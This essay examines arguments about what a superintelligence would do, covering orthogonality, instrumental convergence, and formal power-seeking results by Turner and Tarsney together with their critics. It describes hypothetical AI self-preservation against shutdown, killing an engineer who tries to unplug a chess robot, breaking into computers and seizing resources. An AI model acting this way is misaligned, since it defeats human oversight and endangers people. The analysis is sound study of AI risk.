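# Goal-independence as a test of arguments about what a superintelligence would do

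## What the test asks of an argument about superintelligence

The goal-independence test is a check on arguments that predict what a superintelligence would do. A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at choosing effective means to its ends in nearly every domain. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often argue that this ability would lead an agent to gather resources, understand what people really want, or see the advantages of cooperation. Applying the test means replacing the goal that such an argument gives the agent, explicitly or implicitly, with almost any other goal and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

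The test's name is a convenient label for a pattern of reasoning that no single author or text founded. The pattern recurs in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and their critics use it too. Such a check is useful because people who imagine a mind far beyond the human have mostly human minds to go on, and they can easily build human wishes into their premises without noticing.

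### Ends, means and limit arguments

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of writing an insightful post to gain blog subscribers. The same thing may be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their survival for its own sake, whereas a machine might value survival only because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

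An agent "wants" something, as the word is used here, if it reliably picks the actions that it expects to bring that thing about. The word implies nothing about feelings or urges. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that nobody would say a typical person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, although filing one serves many of the things people care about.

The usual way to make this exact is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though one with serious challengers. An expected utility maximizer has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a score. For each option a, the agent multiplies the score of each outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the option, and adds up the results:

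EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An agent that maximizes expected utility weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose an agent cares only about how many digits of pi it computes, and values each digit equally. One plan will certainly yield 10 billion digits. Another has an even chance of yielding 30 billion or nothing, which averages 15 billion, so the agent takes the gamble. An agent that cares only about paperclips would do the same calculation with paperclips in place of digits. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the assumption that an agent maximizes expected utility is a substantial one, but it concerns how the agent reasons and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

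The definition of intelligence must also leave goals out. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence more broadly, and counted "general wisdom and social skills" among the things at which it would excel. The broader wording is risky here because a reader who takes wisdom to include kindness will conclude from the definition alone that a superintelligence would be kind. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection, that an agent that is good at everything ought to be good at ethics, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses. The narrow definition leaves open whether great intelligence brings good values with it.

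A limit argument infers what an agent would do from the assumption that its intelligence is extremely high, much as mathematicians ask what value a function approaches as its input grows. Arguing this way is reasonable because agents have fewer quirks as they become more skilled. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI safety, gives the example that two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a given problem in the same way than two weak ones, which each have their own oddities. An observer who can work out the best move in a simple position can predict the strong program's move but may well be wrong about the weak one's.

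### Knowing the destination and not the route

In most positions, though, the observer cannot work out the best move. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the observer can still predict the outcome, using the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to foresee its moves, but needs almost no chess skill to foresee who would win a game between them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI systems that act in the real world. The smarter the system, the harder it is to predict its exact steps and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

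The example depends on knowing what the player is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky says so explicitly in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. He tells much the same story about the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and explains that he can predict the outcome because he knows Kasparov's goal. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A program as strong as Stockfish, but built for that variant, would pursue the opposite result from the same position. An onlooker who knew that the program was brilliant, but not which of the two games it was built for, could not predict whether it would have any pieces left at the end.

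In the same essay's second example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He lists what his confidence rests on: the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. These are premises about a goal, competence and circumstances, and predictions of this kind generally need all three. A limit argument assumes competence, and facts about physics, costs and rivals supply at least some of the circumstances. The argument still needs a premise about the goal.

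### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against filling in a superintelligence's goal by asking what any intelligent being would want. He imagines a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it, because they belong to one sexually reproducing species and share one brain architecture. "Artificial intelligence" covers nearly everything outside the dot, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

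Yudkowsky then counts only the minds that someone could fully specify in a trillion bits or fewer. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are about two to the power of a trillion such minds. A claim that all minds do X is false if even one of them doesn't, so it has, in his phrase, "two to the trillionth power chances" to be false. A claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true.

The number of possible mind designs does not by itself make a universal claim about minds improbable, because the designs are not independent trials. A regularity that holds for a reason can hold across all of them. Every mind, for example, must use energy to compute. So the argument cannot refute a universal claim that has a cause behind it, and Yudkowsky himself recommends asking what follows lawfully from the way a particular mind is made. The argument does undermine the inference that all minds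 would act a certain way because one cannot picture a mind that would act otherwise. Yudkowsky warns that people who believe they know what a fully generic mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place and given their own answer.

It also allows claims about what most minds would do. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices in place of a trillion bits, and adds that the argument doesn't rule out such claims. Exceptions don't refute a claim about most minds as long as it still holds for most of them.

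### Bostrom's two theses

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom claimed that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, occur with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. His examples are agents that count the grains of sand on Boracay, compute the decimals of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as they can. He allows some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, so some combinations could still be harder to build than others. Some philosophers reject it because they think that reason rules out certain goals.

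If the thesis is right, it rules out a class of limit arguments. We can't conclude that an agent would care about knowledge, beauty or human beings because it is so intelligent, since an equally intelligent agent could care about sand. This may seem to leave us unable to say anything about a superintelligence whose goal is unknown.

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do, and describes three ways to do so. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it will pursue that goal. If it is a copy of a human brain in software, it may have inherited some of the original's motives. Or we can use convergent instrumental reasons, which don't require knowing the system's final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Bostrom infers this from the usefulness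 of those means. Certain things would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

The convergence thesis is meant to be compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If orthogonality holds, we can't assume that a superintelligence has any particular final goal, but an argument from convergence doesn't need that assumption because it concerns means that would serve nearly all goals. Similarly, a road engineer can predict that most drivers leaving a town will cross the only bridge without knowing where they are going. Bostrom therefore thinks that we can make some predictions "even if we know virtually nothing" about what a superintelligence finally wants. He also thinks such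 predictions become more reliable as the agent becomes more intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. Both informal arguments and mathematical proofs address the separate question of whether the same few means really do serve nearly all goals.

Predictions of this sort are coarse. Bostrom stresses that they cover which means an agent would pursue, but not the specific actions it would take. Stockfish's opponent can foresee how the game will end because they know its goal, whereas an observer who relies on convergence claims to predict something about what an agent will do along the way without knowing its goal.

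### The steps

Anyone can carry out the test with pencil and paper.

1. **State the conclusion**, as something the agent would want or do, and narrowly enough that it could turn out wrong. "It will acquire resources" and "it will mine ore with pickaxes" are different conclusions and may fare differently.
2. **List the premises** under three heads: the agent's competence, its circumstances (what the world offers, what things cost, who else is about) and its goals. Premises about goals are the ones most likely to be missing from the page, because the author took them for granted.
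3. **Replace the final goal**, and hold competence and circumstances fixed. The replacements should have little in common, and a few should be awkward cases, picked because they might break the conclusion. Arbital uses a paperclip maximizer, a diamond maximizer, an agent that wants one button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and an agent that wants a flourishing civilization spread across the galaxies.
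4. **See what survives.** For each goal, the question is whether the action is the best one open to the agent. That it beats doing nothing is not enough. Arbital's comparison is with someone who wants to reach San Francisco: a plane ticket for $20,000 would get the traveller there, and so would one for $400.

The test has three possible results. An argument's conclusion may hold for nearly any goal, whatever the circumstances. Few interesting conclusions do, since nearly every means has drawbacks that in some situations outweigh its benefits. The conclusions that hold this widely tend to be near-truisms, such as that the agent will not give up extra resources for something it has no use for. More often, a conclusion holds for nearly any goal only under certain circumstances, which the conclusion should then state. Or it holds only for goals like ours, in which case it depends on the agent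 having those goals, not on its intelligence.

"Nearly any" is vague, but it can be made more precise. Arbital proposes taking all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions, and calling a strategy convergent if at least 90 per cent of them seem to lead to it. The article acknowledges that the figure is arbitrary. Tarsney instead models ignorance by drawing goals at random. The model favours no outcome in advance, so swapping the scores of two outcomes produces an equally likely utility function. Both proposals survey the goals an agent could have, without describing how anyone builds an agent.

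### Four agents, two conclusions

The test can be applied to four equally competent superintelligent agents. One wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can, another wants to make as many paperclips as it can, a third wants a certain company's logo on the surface of the moon, and the fourth wants to stop existing. The first conclusion to test on them is that a superintelligence will want more computing power.

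The pi agent benefits directly from more processors, because they produce more digits. The paperclip agent has no direct use for processors, but it has mines, factories and perhaps spacecraft to design, and a small improvement in a design is multiplied across its whole output. It will want more computing power until turning another tonne of metal into computers would lead to fewer paperclips than making paperclips from it directly.

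The logo agent is a harder case. Its goal is finite, and one success completes it. Before the launch, extra computation may raise the chance of success from, say, 90 to 99 per cent, so the agent has a reason to want it. After the launch, it might still want computation to check that it had succeeded. Bostrom observes that a similar agent, which wants exactly 32 paperclips, could keep spending resources on repeatedly checking the count, so long as the checks sacrifice nothing that matters to it and no other action scores higher. Each check brings a smaller benefit than the last, but the benefit never quite reaches zero. If computing power were expensive, or if getting it endangered the launch, the agent would do without it.

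The fourth agent is an exception. If it has a command that permanently deletes it, it will use the command at once, because acquiring a larger computer would only delay it. Such an agent is less far-fetched than it sounds, since *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, as a failsafe. But if people guarded the off switch or kept restoring the agent from backups, it might need more computing power to achieve its goal.

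The conclusion holds for nearly any goal if the agent still has something to gain, extra computation would help it gain it, and the benefit outweighs what the agent must give up. Bostrom adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of intelligence of its own. The agent that wants to stop existing would refute a claim about all minds but not a claim about most minds, although four hand-picked agents hardly prove the claim about most minds either.

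The claim that a superintelligence will want humans to thrive does not hold for the pi agent, whose utility function doesn't refer to people. The agent might need engineers to keep the power on, and would then have a reason to keep them alive and working, but only for as long as it needed them. That falls well short of wanting humanity to thrive. Bostrom writes that if such an agent came to expect more digits from a world without humans than from continued cooperation, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The paperclip agent is in the same position. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* describes the general problem with hopeful arguments about it. A person thinks of a kind policy that would yield some paperclips and stops there, while the agent keeps searching and will generally find an unkind policy that yields more.

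The logo agent wants the logo on the moon whether or not anyone sees it. The company's marketing department would want an audience, preferably a prosperous one, but assuming that the agent wants one too reintroduces a human purpose in the step that was supposed to remove it. The agent that wants to stop existing may leave people entirely unharmed if it can end its existence quietly, even though it never wanted anything for them.

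The conclusion therefore holds only for goals like ours. It may still be true of some superintelligence, since Bostrom accepts that people might deliberately build one that values human welfare. But the argument is missing a premise about where that goal comes from. Someone who expects a superintelligence to want humans to thrive has to explain how it got that goal, and the explanation will have to draw on how people made it, because its intelligence doesn't explain the goal.

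### What a pass leaves open

An argument that passes the test does not assume any human value, but it can still be wrong in many other ways. Arbital's pickaxe example shows this. Making paperclips, making diamonds and guarding a button all require material, so if pickaxes were the best way to get material, agents with nearly any goal would use them. That argument assumes no human value, but its conclusion is still absurd because the premise about circumstances is false, as there are better ways to mine.

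More plausible premises can fail in the same way. Arbital's calculation that a superintelligence could turn the reachable universe into 10 to the power of 55 paperclips applies to an agent that is initially unopposed. Bostrom warns that the presence of other agents of similar power complicates the convergent reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend", and that a late starter may find the resources already taken. One has to look at the world the agent would be in to learn whether it would have rivals, since changing its goal from paperclips to diamonds doesn't reveal that.

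An agent can also have a use for something without pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's sentence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. An agent that cares about several things might have an excellent use for more computing power but not pursue it, because getting it would damage something else the agent values.

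## The case that nearly any goal leads to the same means

Writers who expect convergence defend it in two ways. Some argue informally for one means at a time, while others prove theorems by counting possible goals.

### A chess robot and five means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument informally in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He calls such tendencies drives. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains that a system will act on its drives unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he urges designers to counter them by giving systems cooperative goals. Bostrom's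 list of five convergent means largely overlaps with these drives.

Survival is the simplest case. A robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so a robot that wants to play chess has a reason to prevent the unplugging. Omohundro (2016) makes this argument briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* and reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the logic to his friends. The same reasoning applies to any goal that an agent can advance by acting in the future, so Bostrom states it for agents whose final goal extends some way ahead. It also applies to people who get in the way. If the robot expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, killing the engineer would lead to more chess, and a utility function that scores only chess gives murder no negative weight.

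Bostrom's main exception is that software can move to another body or run as several copies, so it may not need any particular machine or copy to survive, as long as something with the same goal does. Omohundro agrees that copies make each loss less serious, but he expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

An agent also has reason to protect its goal from change. If someone changed the chess robot's utility function so that it also valued checkers, it would play less chess, which is worse by its current function. Bostrom considers keeping final goals even more fundamental than survival for software agents. He doesn't include subgoals, because any sensible agent revises those as it learns.

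Both writers describe cases in which an agent would rewrite its final goals. It might start to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and let others inspect the change, because partners would then offer it deals they would otherwise refuse. It might also start to value retaliation, even when retaliating would harm it, because this could deter attackers. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would prefer a partial rewrite to destruction. Bostrom notes that an agent might delete part of its utility function if that part used a lot of storage and hardly ever affected a decision. In all these cases, the change serves the agent's present goals. The exceptions weaken the prediction that a superintelligence's goals will stay the same, but they support the underlying claim that the agent will judge any change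 by the goals it already has.

An agent that predicts and plans better will usually choose better actions, whatever it is trying to achieve. Omohundro stresses that improving how a system learns or searches benefits everything it does afterwards. He doubts that designers could prevent such improvements by forbidding them, because the system would treat the ban as a problem to solve and might, for instance, build a second system to do the forbidden work. He also expects systems to remove their own irrationalities. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better by their own standards, and a clever rival could exploit them.

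Bostrom is more cautious about how much an agent gains from better thinking. An agent that expects no rival to exploit its incoherent beliefs, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having some and saves the effort of fixing them. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent might even have a final goal that requires it to remain ignorant of something. Bostrom believes better thinking would be enormously valuable in one special case, when an agent has nearly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers.

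Better technology lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values. Omohundro discusses this as efficiency, since a system spends resources once to discover a better method and benefits from it for as long as the system exists. He expects it to keep moving resources between its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each. Bostrom notes that an agent also has to learn a new technology and integrate it with what it already uses, which may take more resources than the technology is worth. What counts as an improvement also depends on whose goals are considered. Mechanized looms, for example, made textile production more efficient but threatened the livelihoods of handloom weavers, who had good reasons to oppose them. Even an agent with no serious rivals might leave some technologies undeveloped, as a world government might avoid inventing tools that would help rebels.

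The last means is acquiring resources, which Omohundro defines as space, time, matter and free energy. The chess robot could use more processors to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom argues that most agents would keep having a use for more resources, because advanced technology could convert basic resources into almost anything and would also make them very easy to collect. Once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch could eventually gather resources from much of the reachable universe. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to calculate better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion either, because an agent that discounts the proceeds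 of a distant launch would also discount the resources needed to carry it out. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack the necessary technology or have competitors of similar power.

None of these five arguments relies on a human value, and most of Bostrom's exceptions come from trade-offs and circumstances. The weak point is the phrase "a wide range of final goals", which the informal arguments support with a few examples. Readers have to judge for themselves how many other goals would lead to the same means.

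### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads only to outcome A, while the second lets the agent choose among B, C and D. An observer knows that the agent has a favourite among the four outcomes but has no reason to think it is any particular one. Each outcome is then the favourite with probability 1/4, so the favourite lies behind the second door with probability 3/4.

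Listing the possible goals gives the same answer. Suppose the agent's scores for the four outcomes are 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these scores. Six give the 10 to A, and the other 18 give it to B, C or D. The numbers make no difference as long as one of them is highest. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the probability that the best outcome is there would be 99 per cent.

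The observer can therefore predict which door the agent will take without knowing what it will choose behind it. This prediction depends on the agent controlling the choice. If a die roll picked among B, C and D instead, the second door would be worth only the average of the agent's scores for the three. An agent whose scores were drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, would then be equally likely to take either door.

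### Rewards, permutations and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count goals in this way for agents that act over many steps. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, represents the agent's final goal. A policy specifies which action to take in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, so their theorem is literally a limit argument.

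Their main example is a small map where the agent's starting point has three exits. One leads directly to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left, which has an upper and a lower position beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in the lower position indefinitely, but it has to step back down after each visit to the upper one. The third leads to a similar room on the right, where the agent can stay in either position. Once the agent has entered a room, it cannot return to the start.

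Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

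Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single reward. Either position in the right-hand room has 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. The lower position on the left has about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can occupy the upper position only every other step.

These figures depend on the assumed spread of rewards. If an observer were certain that the agent's reward came from being shut down, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare permutations of a reward function, which assign the same rewards to different states, just as the 24 lists assigned the same scores to different outcomes. They say that "most" reward functions favour going right if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour right as favour left.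 A tie satisfies this definition.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes left strictly better and swaps the rewards of the left-hand room with those of the matching states on the right. The agent can now get on the right everything it could previously get on the left, so the swapped function makes right strictly better. Each function that favors left is paired in this way with a different function that favors right, so at least as many functions favor right as left. The agent can also remain in the upper position on the right but not on the left, and for some reward functions this extra option makes right strictly better.

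A related result about shutdown applies to an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, and so only about where it ends up. The map has four states in which the agent could stay for good: the shutdown state, one position on the left and two on the right. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is the best of the four at most one time in four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any one such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, provided that alternatives exist. An agent that has shut down can't reach the alternatives, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown altogether.

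They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost gets a single "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions would therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's own scoring. Keeping options open can also be harmless. The same mathematics suggests that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to smash the vase immediately, since that would rule out every future in which the vase is intact.

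Turner and colleagues use another small map to show that the theorem isn't true simply by definition. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet northeast is the better move for two thirds of the reward functions. This is possible because POWER measures how well agents could do on average, not how many of them would do better with a given move, and a state with high POWER can be out of the way for most of them.

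Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that can't find the best policy. Some series of actions would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that the person has the power to win the lottery. As an agent learns more about its environment, the power it can actually use gets closer to the power it would have if it could find the best policy. This is a reason to expect the theorem to describe very capable agents better than weak ones.

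The theorem applies only to finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues state that it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In 2023 Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post about similar results. He called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because the reward functions used in training are not goals.

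### Random agents

Many goals don't consist of rewards that add up step by step. An agent may care only about the final outcome. Tarsney therefore uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and lets the agent's utility function score those outcomes in any way. The set of outcomes is finite and contains at least three.

His "random agent" maximizes expected utility for a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that satisfies three conditions. The distribution favours no outcome in advance, and it excludes no region of possible utility functions, however small. It also gives probability zero to complete indifference, because an agent that scored every outcome equally would have no goals. If two options tie, the agent picks between them at random.

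Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for any way of ranking situations. All three concern a random agent choosing between two situations, one of which ranks higher.

- **Weak convergence**: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the other.
- **Strict convergence**: the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.
- **Absolute convergence**: the agent chooses the higher-ranked situation with probability 1.

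Each definition requires the claim to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. An observer can therefore rely on a convergent ranking without knowing, for instance, whether most agents are easy or hard to please.

Tarsney proposes rankings of power, which he understands as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If there are three outcomes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each certain outcome. The lotteries available to an agent in some situation form a patch in this triangle. The patch has no dents or holes, because an agent that could get either of two lotteries could also choose between them at random to get any mixture of the two.

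According to Proposition 1, when one situation's patch contains another's and extends beyond it, the ranking by inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The agent can never do worse with the larger patch, since everything in the smaller one is still available. At worst the two situations tie and the agent picks at random. For any lottery outside the smaller patch, some utility function scores it above everything inside, because a straight line can always separate a patch without dents from a point outside it. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and the distribution gives this group a probability above zero. These agents are certain to choose the larger patch and no agent strictly prefers the smaller one, so the larger patch is the more likely choice.

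Proposition 2 covers the case where the smaller patch lies entirely inside the larger one, without touching its edge. The ranking is then absolutely convergent, so every agent that isn't completely indifferent chooses the larger patch, whatever its preferences are. The best lottery in the smaller patch has some room around it on all sides within the larger patch, so the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The resulting lottery is better than anything in the smaller patch.

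Neither proposition settles the two-door example, because A isn't available behind the second door. Tarsney covers such cases with results that allow outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues do. If the larger patch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger patch as the smaller. If that copy lies entirely in the larger patch's interior, the agent is more likely to choose the larger patch.

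### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney uses the two propositions to support several of the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so the only lottery left to it is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could obtain that same lottery by doing nothing, survival would offer everything that destruction offers and usually more. This assumes that an idle agent leaves the world as it would be if the agent were gone. Real machines use electricity and take up space even when idle, and people may react to their presence, so the two lotteries will rarely match exactly.

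Information works in a similar way. An agent that learns something can always ignore it and act as it would have done anyway, so learning never removes a lottery from the set. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximizer. The information must be free in a broad sense. Bostrom points out that the standard calculation assumes that the agent attaches no final value to knowing or not knowing, and that other agents can't see what it knows. A negotiator whose opponents can tell that she knows her company's lowest acceptable price might be better off not knowing it. Information that will never change the agent's decisions is also worth nothing to it.

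The case for acquiring resources requires the strongest assumption, which is that more money, energy or computing power would make an agent more effective at whatever it might attempt. If so, the resources would expand its patch in every direction and Proposition 2 would apply. Tarsney acknowledges that this assumption takes "quite a bit of idealization". If a resource helps with some ends and leaves others unaffected, the smaller patch may touch the edge of the larger one, in which case only the weaker Proposition 1 applies. If acquiring the resource closes off even one lottery that the agent could otherwise have had, neither proposition applies.

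That last problem affects survival and information as well. Tarsney admits that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one set of options will rarely contain another completely. He defends the propositions as idealizations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games, which economists find useful although nobody plays such games. The comparison is fair if the trade-offs are small next to the gains, but the propositions don't establish how often they are.

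### What an agent would give up

Propositions 1 and 2 may look like elaborate ways of saying that it is good to have more options. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, makes this kind of complaint about a similar notion of power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting.

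Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary, but replies that the propositions cover more specific means, such as survival, and that they show what risks an agent would accept to have more power. Suppose an agent can either safely take the smaller of two sets of lotteries or try for the larger set, with probability p of getting an outcome it dislikes instead. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, every agent with a preference will take the risk as long as p is low enough. For example, an agent that expects 0.6 from the smaller set, 0.8 from the larger set and 0 from the bad outcome will accept any risk below 25 per cent, because 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6. If the larger set merely includes the smaller one, some agents would take a risk to get the larger set, but none would take a risk to get the smaller one.

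A similar calculation can be done for the two doors. Each of the four outcomes gets a score drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any outcome it chooses behind the second door. With no penalty, 75 per cent of random agents take the second door. With a penalty of 0.1, about 65 per cent still do. The first door becomes more popular only when the penalty exceeds roughly 0.25.

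This answers the charge of triviality, since a definition alone couldn't predict that agents would give something up for the larger set. Proposition 2 guarantees that the larger set is worth more to every agent with a preference, but not how much more. The difference could be so small that an agent would accept only a tiny risk to get the larger set.

Gallow himself accepts part of the defenders' case in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even if an agent's desires are randomly selected, rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. Thorstad notes that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open. Whether biases like these would lead an agent to seek power over people remains in dispute.

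The difference in value could be large for a superintelligence. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation could be better for an expected utility maximizer, because it could pick its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power would therefore have a strong reason to try for it under almost any goal, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying.

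## The case that these means depend on the goal after all

An agent will seek power if it expects to gain more than it loses. Critics of the convergence thesis point out that how much it stands to lose depends partly on what it wants. They argue that the thesis therefore fails the test its defenders apply to more hopeful predictions. In their view, if we assume nothing about the goal, the conclusion that a superintelligence will gather resources or resist shutdown either doesn't follow or follows only in a weak form.

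### From useful to pursued

Gallow thinks Bostrom is wrong to infer what agents will probably pursue from what would help most of them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. We can't predict whether an agent will pursue something without knowing what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, what would happen if it failed and what else it could do.

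Thorstad argues that even if Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit are both true, so that a wide range of agents would benefit from power and would pursue it, they might stop well short of harming anyone. Arguments for catastrophe therefore need a third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue these means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would rob a bank. Thorstad could use the money, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, and most people find the idea unappealing as well as unrealistic.

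The bank example shows that Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, but it can't show that a superintelligence would hold back. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank are human values, and the agent that computes digits of pi has no interest in fairness. An argument that it would show similar restraint would itself fail the test. So the defenders have to add the premise that the agent cares little about whatever its pursuit of power would destroy. The pi agent meets this condition because its inventors gave it only one goal.

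### What it means for a cost to be low

Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at so little cost that it would hardly ever have a reason not to. Gallow answers that "a cost is something you don't want", so anyone who says the costs would be low for an agent is already making a claim about its desires. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, and doing so would only delay the milk. A human planner might accept an hour's delay in exchange for much better technology, but this agent would not, because it cares only about avoiding delay.

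Some drawbacks of using these means don't depend on the goal, however. The time and energy that a project takes, and its chance of failure, depend on the agent's abilities and circumstances, and greater skill usually reduces all three. Even the milk agent would take a detour of one second if it saved a minute on the road. The claim that a superintelligence could acquire resources faster and more safely than people can therefore passes the test. But acquiring them may still not be worthwhile, because that depends on how the agent values the gain compared with the remaining drawbacks.

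The two doors show how much this comparison matters. Suppose again that the four scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the second door costs the agent an amount c. If A, the only outcome behind the first door, has the score a, the agent takes the second door when at least one of the other three scores more than a + c. The chance that all three fall short is (a + c)³, provided that a + c is below 1, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − (a + c)³. Averaging this over the possible values of a gives

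P(second door) = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

The probability that a random agent chooses the second door falls from 75 per cent with no penalty to about 50 per cent with a penalty of 0.25 and 27 per cent with a penalty of 0.5. Adding more outcomes behind that door only partly offsets the penalty. With 99 outcomes, a penalty of 0.49 lowers the probability from 99 per cent to 50. A penalty of 0.5 turns most random agents away however many outcomes are added.

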